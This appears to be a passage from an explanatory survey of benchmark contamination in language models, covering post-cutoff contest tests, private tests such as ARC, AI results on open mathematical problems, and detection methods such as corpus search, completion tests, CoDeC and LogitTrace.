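The estimate also depends on what N and M count. It treats all 10¹² training items as problems of the tested kind, which greatly exaggerates the risk. It also treats every problem as equally likely, which understates the risk for easy tasks because people mostly write problems with small, round numbers. For M, the researchers count combinations of settings and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), but two seeds can produce the same problem. One of the 44 tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, and its classic form has essentially one problem for each number of disks.

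They used random seed 42 in all their experiments so that others could reproduce them. Anyone with the program could therefore generate the same test problems and train on them. Using a new seed for each test avoids this, but then no two models face the same questions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that constantly updated benchmarks make it hard to track progress over time.

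In the version that Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2% on the hardest group of tasks and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27.2%. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8% without tools. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The scores reflect more than whether a model knows a method. For example, a model may know how to solve Sudokus, and be able to write a correct program for one, but still make a mistake when it fills in the grid by hand.

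### Fresh problems of a familiar kind

A generator for the question "What is the last digit of aᵇ?", with a and b each running up to 32 million, can produce about 10¹⁵ problems, so by the contamination formula it is as safe as the tasks in BeyondBench. But the answer depends only on the last digit of a and the remainder when b is divided by 4. That makes 10 × 4 = 40 cases, and a model that has learned them can answer every question, even if none of the test problems appeared in its training data.

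The same is true of larger categories. BeyondBench's tasks include Sudoku, graph colouring and Fibonacci sequences, which are standard in textbooks and programming courses, so the models had surely seen how to solve them. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that templates cover only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. New numbers prevent a model from recalling the answer, but the method is still familiar. The knights-and-knaves puzzles described earlier also show this, since models fine-tuned on some of them got better at new ones.

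Before a problem generator can run, someone has to write a program that computes the right answers, so it can cover only kinds of problem with a known method, and that method is usually in the training data. Generating more instances or adding more templates of the usual sort doesn't remove this limit. The generated problems can still be hard, and long ones test whether a model carries out the method without mistakes. To find problems that may need an unfamiliar idea, testers need people to invent them, such as those who write problems for contests held after a model's training cutoff.

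## Tests written after training, private tests and unsolved problems

A problem first published after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, can't have been in that data. Testers can therefore control for exposure even when a developer keeps the data secret, as long as they know the cutoff and when each problem was published. They compare the model's accuracy on problems published before and after the cutoff. Lower accuracy on the later problems may mean that the model recalled some of the earlier answers, but the later problems may also be harder.

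### Datasets released before and after data collection

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared whole datasets in this way. They tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023 on 16 classification datasets, such as one for judging whether a film review is positive. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat a baseline that gives every item the most common label.

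Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without prompt examples. In 51 of the 56 pairs of a model and a later dataset, the model also failed to produce examples of the task when asked, and it beat the baseline by a significant margin in only one of those 51. The difference concerns task contamination, because when a dataset is released after a model's training data was collected, neither its training examples nor its test items are in that data.

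Li and Flanigan acknowledge that datasets may have become harder over time, so they removed tasks known to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K. They also found that a dataset's release year didn't predict the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it (R² = 0.001). But some later datasets could still be harder for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on them. Several cover specialised material, such as legal wills and statements by the US Federal Reserve. Fine-tuning teaches a model what the annotators meant by each label, and without it the model has to guess.

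The other confound is that a dataset can leak before its official release. Researchers tested the Federal Reserve dataset on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used their inputs to update the models. Such updates would raise scores on the later datasets and hide part of the effect.

The 56 later pairs also come from only seven datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 56 independent pairs would be. A smaller check supports the main finding more directly. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built from LLaMA, for examples of each task. The fine-tuned model beat LLaMA in all five cases with more than one example, by 7 to 15 points, but in only four of the 18 cases with none. However, three of the five cases are versions of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

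### Contest problems from before and after the cutoff

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly contest for US high-school students, with 30 problems across its two papers. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, scored 0.74 on problems from 1983 to 2023 and 0.50 on those from 2024. The model's training data ended in 2023.

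| Model | 500 problems, 1983–2023 | 30 problems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 13.3% |

Huang and colleagues suspect contamination, because the 2024 contest was no harder for people. The median contestant solved 5.0 of 15 problems, compared with 4.81 in earlier years. o1-preview's drop is also unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 2.6 standard errors even with only 30 new problems.

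But every model in the table did worse on the 2024 problems. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, almost a year after the contest, so R1 may well have trained on those problems. Its score still fell 12 points. If that drop measures how much harder the new problems are for models, only the other 12 points of o1-preview's drop need another explanation. Those 12 points have a standard error of about 12, so the true difference could easily be zero.

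Models also have an advantage on the older problems, which have been online longer and appear in other collections. According to *Echo Chamber* (2025), AIME problems from before 2022 may overlap with the MATH dataset, which developers commonly use for training. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the paper's one-billion-parameter models improved noticeably on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but hardly at all on those from 2022 to 2024.

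The size of the drop also depends on the model and the year. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that several reasoning models did 7% to 30% worse on the 2025 contest than on earlier ones, and that o1 had the smallest drop.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examines why one model, whose training data ended in July 2024, solved 58.5% of the 1983–2024 problems but only 36.7% of the 2025 ones. On the older problems, the model finished its reasoning 62.0% of the time and was right in 90.3% of those cases. When it didn't finish, it was still right 6.6% of the time, perhaps from memory. On the 2025 problems, it finished only 11 of 30 and got all 11 right, but it got none of the other 19 right.

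By these figures, the most obvious kind of recall explains little of the gap of almost 22 points, because unfinished answers contribute only 0.38 × 6.6 ≈ 2.5 points to the older score. Nearly all of the rest comes from the model finishing less often on the newer problems. The paper attributes this to harder or less familiar problems rather than memorised answers. Recall could still matter, because a model that remembers the right method for a problem is more likely to finish it.

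### Separating unfamiliar problems from harder ones

A tester can estimate how much harder the new problems are by also testing models whose training data ends after all the problems came out. If their accuracy drops as much as that of the original model, the original model's cutoff probably isn't the cause. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) did this for a task in which models write test inputs for programs from the coding site LeetCode. OpenAI's o3-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, scored about 0.89 times as high on later programs as on earlier ones. Three models with later cutoffs had a similar drop, probably because the later programs required longer chains of execution, averaging 289 statements instead of 220.

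Forecasting tests have the same problem. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed or stopped early. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen stopped trial as riskier than a randomly chosen completed one (0.5 is chance). On trials whose status became final in December 2025 or later, after GPT-5.5's cutoff, GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.647 and Claude's fell from 0.899 to 0.722.

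Claude's training data ran until mid-2026, so many of those trials were not new to it. On the 43 that became final after its own cutoff, it scored 0.824, higher than on the whole group. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain all of its drop, though only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped, too few for a precise estimate.

A record's date can also be later than the event it describes. Before 2024, 27 of the 136 trials in the later group had reached primary completion, the point when researchers collect the last data for the main result. News about these trials could have appeared online long before their official status changed, and a model could have trained on it.

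### New problems of an old kind

Testing a model on problems written after its training, like testing it on generated problems, rules out recall of the answer but not of the method. A contest in 2027 might ask for the last digit of 7²⁰²⁷, and any model that knows the last digits of powers repeat in a cycle could answer.

Several benchmarks refresh their questions so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes three of them. LatestEval takes its questions from recent texts, LiveBench replaces tasks on a rolling schedule, and LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests. The paper goes further by asking about a geopolitical crisis that began after the training cutoff of every model it tested, and it limits each question to information available at a given point in the crisis.

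Live contests help show how hard new problems are, because people attempt them at the same time. If most contestants also find this year's problems harder, the added difficulty can explain a model's lower score without assuming that it memorized earlier problems. Contestants can't recall this year's answers either, although they have usually practised on past contests. New contest problems can still resemble old ones, as the many semantic duplicates of Codeforces problems in Olmo 3's training data suggest.

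A refreshed benchmark also becomes vulnerable to contamination if testers keep using old editions. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) appeared in September 2026 and used LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, which any recently trained model could have seen, yet it describes the benchmark as inherently preventing contamination. The 2024 AIME has the same problem. *PHYBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved all 30 problems and averaged above 99% over 16 runs, and raises the possibility of memorisation. A stronger model might also solve them all without memorisation, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

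In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) instead attach a date to every question. Their benchmark has 23,777 puzzles from a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems for one another, and 254 of the puzzles date from May or June 2026. They ran nine models without tools on a sample of 255 text puzzles. The table shows the six best models.

| Model | Training data ends before May 2026 | Accuracy |
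|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 62.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | No | 51.1% |

These scores mostly reflect older puzzles. Of the 255, 163 date from 2020 or earlier and 56 from after April 2026. A model that solves about 75% of the puzzles would have to score roughly 13 points lower on the 56 new ones than on the other 199 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Sharma and colleagues call the recent puzzles a useful check, not a decisive test, and note that a change in difficulty over time could look like an effect of exposure.

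A puzzle's category can also be centuries old. One of these puzzles uses Bacon's cipher, which dates from the early 1600s and writes each letter as a group of five A's and B's. A cipher puzzle posted in June 2026 could use it too. Ciphers were still among the three hardest of the common puzzle types for eight of the nine models, so familiar methods don't make such puzzles easy.

### Private tests with unfamiliar rules

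An organiser can also keep the test problems off the web instead of relying on dates. The best-known example is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by recolouring the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks with different rules and kept 200 private.

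Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. Suppose a developer expects a test to include last-digit problems and writes a cycle-finding routine into a program. The program may then solve these problems without having been given one before, but the developer did the reasoning in advance. Chollet argues that a test of general ability needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, or the score partly measures the developers' preparation.

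Even when a test is private, a model may have trained on similar questions. ARC's public tasks show developers the format and the sort of rule to expect. OpenAI trained the version of o3 that set an ARC record in December 2024 on three quarters of the public training tasks. That training doesn't make the result recall, since the private tasks have other rules, but it made the style of problem familiar. A private question also leaves the organiser's control once the tester sends it to a company's model, as may have happened with the Federal Reserve dataset.

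Unlike a category-excluded prompt, an ARC prompt includes several examples of the task's rule. ARC relies on that rule being rare or absent in the training data. Success on ARC is therefore evidence that a model can infer a rule from examples, which a category-excluded prompt can't test.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall a complete solution to an unsolved problem. Until recently, such problems were of little practical use as tests because models solved hardly any of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) covers the papers OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. For 42% of the 372, the proof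 comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists the Unique Games Conjecture among the results. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove it, told Aaronson that the proof uses a completely new code (a way of encoding information) and a strange recursive construction to test it. This is a first impression, but Moshkovitz knew the existing approaches well and didn't recognise this one.

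In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by roughly √n at most. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code prove the right statement. The literature contained no earlier proof to copy.

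A few cases are stronger still, because the literature pointed the wrong way:

- Many experts were confident that ω, the number that measures how fast computers can multiply large matrices, equals 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, as Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recounts.
- Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs at distance exactly 1. An OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.
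- Quanta Magazine describes an object that AI found even though an influential 1996 paper had asserted that it couldn't exist.

A model that repeated the prevailing view would have got all three wrong, just as copying gave wrong answers in the test with invented word endings. Here, though, nobody knew the right answer in advance.

### What a model can still recall

A model can't recall the full solution to an open problem, but it may still recall earlier results that the solution uses. The refutation of Erdős's conjecture uses powerful results from algebraic number theory that people had proved long before. Another result in the October release shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, which is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on this result presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.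 Anthropic similarly described a partial result that Claude found in August 2026 as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

Models use recalled solution segments, as mathematicians do, but choose and combine them in new ways. For a hard problem, that is usually the part where people had been stuck. This counts as reasoning by the behavioural definition, because the steps fit a problem that no earlier text had solved. The same model may not reason on every familiar problem. OpenAI's model solved 9% of the problems it received, and those may be the ones whose pieces were already available.

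The prompt can also supply segments. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then went far beyond him. He says the argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for an easier version of the problem. The proof is still new, but Claude had help choosing the starting point.

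Outsiders mostly can't check this for OpenAI's results, because the company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The citations are also a poor guide to which earlier work the model relied on, since Moshkovitz found those in the Unique Games paper often irrelevant.

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution that the tester doesn't know about. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions by searching the literature. This was useful, but it was recall or retrieval, and a tester who trusted the label would have counted it as reasoning. The refutation of Erdős's distance conjecture is safer evidence of reasoning, because mathematicians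 had worked on the conjecture for decades and it turned out to be false.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Other mathematicians had been reading the draft for months, so a tester can't assume that nobody has written up an attempt at an unsolved problem. Likewise, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

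Disputes over credit also often depend on what the model had access to. OpenAI's model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed this approach. Their method was public, so a model could have learned it in training. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been quietly working on the same approach with Alpöge, argued that a model wouldn't find it within days from the problem statement alone. A full record of the prompts and the model's attempts would show whether the model or its users came up with the idea of adding a force.

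## Traces of memorised solutions in training data and inside models

In most of the tests so far, researchers infer recall from a change in scores. They can also look for the recalled material itself in the training data, in what a model can complete from memory, or in the network's activity while it answers. Such a trace can show that a model had seen a solution before, but it is harder to show that the model relied on it.

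### Searching the training data for solutions

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public training corpora, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to the Python benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval. The Pythia and CodeGen-NL models were trained on the Pile, and StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack.

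For each solution, they slid a window of the same length through the code files, one character at a time, and scored how few edits would turn the text in the window into the solution. They kept the 500 closest matches per problem and compared them with the solution again using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that ignores variable names and spacing. They used the higher of the two scores and counted a solution as "seen" if it scored 100.

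Some copies score higher on text and others on structure. One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and its solution compares the length of the list with the number of distinct members. The Stack contains a graph function that makes the same comparison with different names, and it scored 79 on text and 93 on structure. For another problem, the Stack contains nearly the whole solution, but mostly as comments, which Dolos ignores. That copy scored 91 on text and 0 on structure.

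| Benchmark | Solutions seen in the Pile | Solutions seen in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |

The Stack had already gone through a string-matching filter for both benchmarks.

The largest StarCoderBase model solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions had the closest matches in the training data, and 22% of the tenth with the most distant matches. On HumanEval, it solved 75% and 31%, though a tenth of HumanEval is only 16 problems. Removing the seen problems lowered its MBPP accuracy from 41.6% to 33.8%, which implies that it had solved about 71% of them.

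Short, standard programs may be both easier to write and more likely to appear in a corpus, so Riddell and colleagues tested whether the seen MBPP problems were easier by giving them to models trained on the other corpus. Pythia and CodeGen-NL generally did worse on these problems than on the rest, so the problems don't seem to be easier. The test works less well for HumanEval because the two corpora contain many of the same solutions.

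The search covered only code files, so it missed solutions in forum posts and on web pages. It also gives low scores to programs that solve the problem differently, which would include some of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

### Completing a question from its first words

Outsiders can't search the training data of most models, but they can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark's questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they wrote the rest word for word.

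| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME and this edition of LiveMathBench. Its score of zero on both suggests that it wasn't just good at guessing how maths questions end. Minerva Math dates from 2022, so a benchmark can be public for years without a model memorising its text.

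In one case, the prompt contained only the first 40% of the question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the original ending, "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and correctly answered 7 (the number of divisors of 24 above 1). Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question. Completing a question from a longer prompt is weaker evidence of memorisation, because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each question, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH500, and Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B each completed 5% of LiveMathBench.

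Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH500 questions correctly when shown only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.0% for LiveMathBench. The test shows that the model recalled questions, but it may have then solved them rather than recalled their answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data also included worked solutions, since some of the model's responses contain coherent steps and even code, but a model working out the problem could produce those too. The result matters for several experiments described earlier, including the tests of saved solutions by Shekar and colleagues, which ran Qwen2.5 models on MATH.

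Memorised questions may also distort research on training. Wu and colleagues repeated a puzzling experiment in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 but didn't help a Llama model. On freshly generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps, only rewards for accurate answers gave steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped the Qwen model retrieve memorised answers. Another explanation, partly supported by their data, is that the model started with a low score because the test's chat format was new to it. Most of the gain only brought it back to its score without that format. The long decimal arithmetic problems also differ from MATH questions in many ways besides being new.

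### Same-dataset examples as a detector

A category-excluded prompt leaves out same-category examples because they might help the model. CoDeC, a method from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, is the mirror image. It adds such examples and treats a lack of help as a sign that the model has already trained on the dataset or something like it. The steps are:

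1. Take an item x from the dataset and record the average log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of x, chosen at random, and record the average again for x alone, ignoring its first ten tokens.
3. Compute Δ(x), the second average minus the first.
4. Repeat this for every item. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is below zero.

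If the dataset is unfamiliar to the model, the extra item shows its style and structure, which usually makes x easier to predict. If the dataset is already familiar, the extra item adds little and can disrupt recall of memorised text. For example, Pythia 1.4B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, assigned a higher probability to a GSM8K word problem about boys and girls in a class after a problem about ticket prices. It assigned a lower probability to a physics abstract from its training data after another physics abstract.

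On 13 models with public training data, CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%, which means that a dataset from the training data almost always scored higher than one from outside it. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%. Some of CoDeC's separation may come from the kind of text, because the training datasets were mostly collections such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, whose items share a format that one example reveals. This is less worrying because unseen prose, such as a newly digitised book and news articles, scored at most about 60%, and fine-tuning a model on any of ten datasets pushed its score on that dataset above 90%.

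Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning and a score between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. Very varied datasets can score up to 60% even if the model has never seen them, because a random example does little to help the model predict the next item. The researchers therefore recommend comparing the score with that of an older model that can't have seen the dataset.

Even a very high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a Pythia model also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't trained on. This is an advantage when judging a category-excluded test, because the tester wants to know about task contamination as well as leaked items. But the score covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which items the model has seen.

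Some features of the data or model can distort the method's scores. A dataset of near-identical items scores low even if the model trained on it, and adding labels or changing the spacing also lowers the score. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Its confidence fell even when the example was an exact copy of the item, because it kept predicting the end of the text and a switch to a chat.

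In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check their own test sets. Their GSM8K+ test set keeps the word problems from GSM8K but gives the four arithmetic operations new meanings, so a memorised answer is wrong.

| Dataset | Pythia 1.4B (reference) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Falcon3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14.9% | 26.3% | 45.9% | 51.2% | 70.8% |
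| GSM8K | 1.3% | 21.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% | 78.1% |
| GSM8K+ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All four newer models score well above the reference on the first two datasets, which probably reflects some exposure. Senatorov and colleagues make the stronger claim that much of the MATH test set is solvable by recall, but the score counts items that became less probable after an example, not items whose answers the model remembers. By the thresholds above, only Falcon3 reaches even the ambiguous range.

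The zeros for GSM8K+ can't mean that Falcon3 has lost the memorised word problems that gave it 78.1%. Each GSM8K+ item defines the new operations, probably in the same pattern each time, so one example makes the next item much easier to predict. A benchmark's formatting can therefore prevent the detector from finding problems the model has memorised.

### Which training documents influenced an answer

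Corpus search and CoDeC look for exposure. Influence estimates ask whether a particular document affected a particular answer. The exact way to find out would be to remove the document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues, whose work on slope calculations came up earlier, used an approximation:

influence(d) ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

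Here ∇log p(d) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of document d, and ∇log p(answer) is the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. The influence is high if learning the document would also make the answer more probable, and a value of 1 means that the answer's log-probability rises by 1. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

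Mathematical answers rarely appeared among the most influential documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they appeared for 7.4% of questions, even counting answers whose steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another for (7 − 4) × 7. For the larger model, they did not appear for any question.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search of the data found answers to individual steps, but in documents that weren't among the most influential. These answers would count as exposure in a corpus search, but the influence estimates suggest that the model made little use of them.

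The main limit is that Ruis and colleagues ranked only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the highly ranked documents were relevant. The estimates also leave out fine-tuning and cover only part of each network.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on material they knew was in that data and material they believed was not. The factual questions were multiple choice with four options. The seen questions came from training documents, and the unseen ones concerned events after March 25, 2025. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of the seen questions and about 44% of the unseen ones. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 70% to 76% and about 33%, respectively.

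Part of this gap comes from how they chose the unseen questions. They dropped every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly without answer options, even once in 11 tries, so the remaining questions were ones that all three models had failed. A gap also appeared without this filter, though its size varied.

The gap mostly closed in mathematics. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for the versions trained with reinforcement learning. MetaMath here is a set of rewritten maths problems from the models' training data.

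| Model | GSM8K training set (seen) | MetaMath (seen) | GSM8K test set (unseen) | GSM1k (unseen) | GSM-Symbolic (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.2% | 66.6% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 65.7% |
| 13B | 85.7% | 72.9% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| 32B | 90.1% | 72.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

GSM8K's training and test problems give the fairest comparison because they come from one collection. Training on the exact problems raised scores by about 6 points at 7B and 2.5 points at 32B. All three models did worse on MetaMath problems they had trained on than on GSM8K test problems they hadn't, so difficulty affected scores more than exposure did.

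Ye and colleagues call success on the unseen problems generalisation, but only the individual problems were new. The models had trained on thousands of GSM8K problems, and the "unseen" sets either come from GSM8K or were written to resemble it. The framework also relies on exact string matching, which misses paraphrases. It therefore shows that these models can solve a problem without having trained on that particular one, but not how they would do without having trained on its category.

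### Which words in a chain of thought follow the corpus

Li and colleagues, who studied the miscounted pitangas, score each token of a chain of thought. They take the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point and rank them twice, once by the model's probability and once by how often each follows the preceding words in the training data. The local score is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. For two other scores, the second ranking instead uses how often each token occurs in the training data together with influential words from the question or from earlier in the answer.

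For the wrong count of pitangas, the preceding words scored 0.81, earlier parts of the answer 0.24 and the question 0.03. In a problem written in binary, the model converted a number to 180 instead of 150. The preceding words scored −0.19 for this error, which the paper traces to digits in the question.

On GSM8K, OLMo 2 13B's correct steps had higher scores than its wrong ones. When Li and colleagues rewrote the problems with larger numbers, decimals or binary, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6% and the wrong steps had the higher scores. Common patterns seem to help with common problems and mislead on unusual ones, though the rewritten problems also require harder arithmetic.

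The paper attributes 67% of errors to the preceding words, but this isn't the share of errors that memorisation caused. The method assigns each wrong token to whichever of three sources scores highest, even if all three scores are low. The preceding words are the most common of these sources, but picking a source at random would still give each one a third of the errors. Using the scores to find mistakes gives better evidence. In faulty steps on word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random.

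The method needs a searchable training corpus, and Li and colleagues found only two open model families that had one, OLMo and Pythia. Pythia was too weak at GSM8K to be useful. The method also relies on other models to find the faulty steps and wrong tokens, which adds errors.

### Answers that form early in the network

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can turn the activity at any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this at the point where a model begins its answer to a maths problem. It records each layer's probability for each digit from 0 to 9, how concentrated these probabilities are, and how they have changed since the layer before. Models tended to settle on a digit at an earlier layer for problems they had apparently memorised, and *LogitTrace* trains a small separate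 network to recognise this pattern.

The table compares it with the completion test for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the share of contaminated problems flagged, then the share of clean problems wrongly flagged.

| Version of the problem | LogitTrace | Completion test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6%, 5.6% | 100.0%, 11.6% |
| Reworded | 63.1%, 2.2% | 16.7%, 3.7% |
| Translated into French | 20.0%, 1.5% | 12.2%, 2.6% |

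The completion test scores 100% on the original problems because He and colleagues used it to label them, counting a problem from MATH500 or older AIME contests as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly. Their clean problems came from the 2025 AIME, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. The contaminated and clean problems therefore differ in source and probably in difficulty, and a model might settle early on the answer to an easy problem whether or not it had seen the problem before. He and colleagues also describe the clean sets as newer than all the models, which is wrong for Minerva Math, although Qwen2.5 could complete hardly any of that benchmark's questions in Wu and colleagues' test.

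He and colleagues also ran a test that avoids these differences. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of problems and applied the same detector, LogitTrace, before and after. With the largest adapter, the share of problems the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, and the share LogitTrace flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. Training on the problems did change the pattern, but the detector missed more than half of them even though the model had trained on them 32 times.

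Early commitment may not be a general sign of memory either. In the small networks that Du and colleagues trained on wrong sums, the memorised errors took over only at the last layer.

### When the recalled step is also the right one

A chain of thought for the last digit of 7⁵⁰ might include the line 7 × 7 = 49. A corpus search will find that line in many places, and token tracing will probably give it a high score for memorisation. But a model that worked out the multiplication would write the same line, so neither result shows that the model recalled it.

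How much a matching text counts as evidence of recall depends on the ratio

P(the model writes this text if it recalls it) / P(the model writes this text if it works it out).

For 49, both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is about 1 and the match is no evidence. If half of all programmers would write the Python check on distinct numbers the same way from scratch, the ratio is 2, which is weak evidence. The missing 40% of a MATH500 question is different, because a model can't work out what someone else chose to ask. Llama 3.1 8B got the wording right for 3.8% of the questions, and some of those may have been recall. Taking 3.8% as the chance of a lucky guess gives a ratio of about 26.

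The most useful traces of memorisation are details that a correct derivation wouldn't produce, such as arbitrary wording or a mistake common in the training data. A correct, familiar step could come from either reasoning or recall, so it needs a different test. Riddell and colleagues gave the same problems to models trained on other data. Senatorov and colleagues changed the meaning of the plus sign, so that a model that recalls 3 + 4 = 7 gets the wrong answer.
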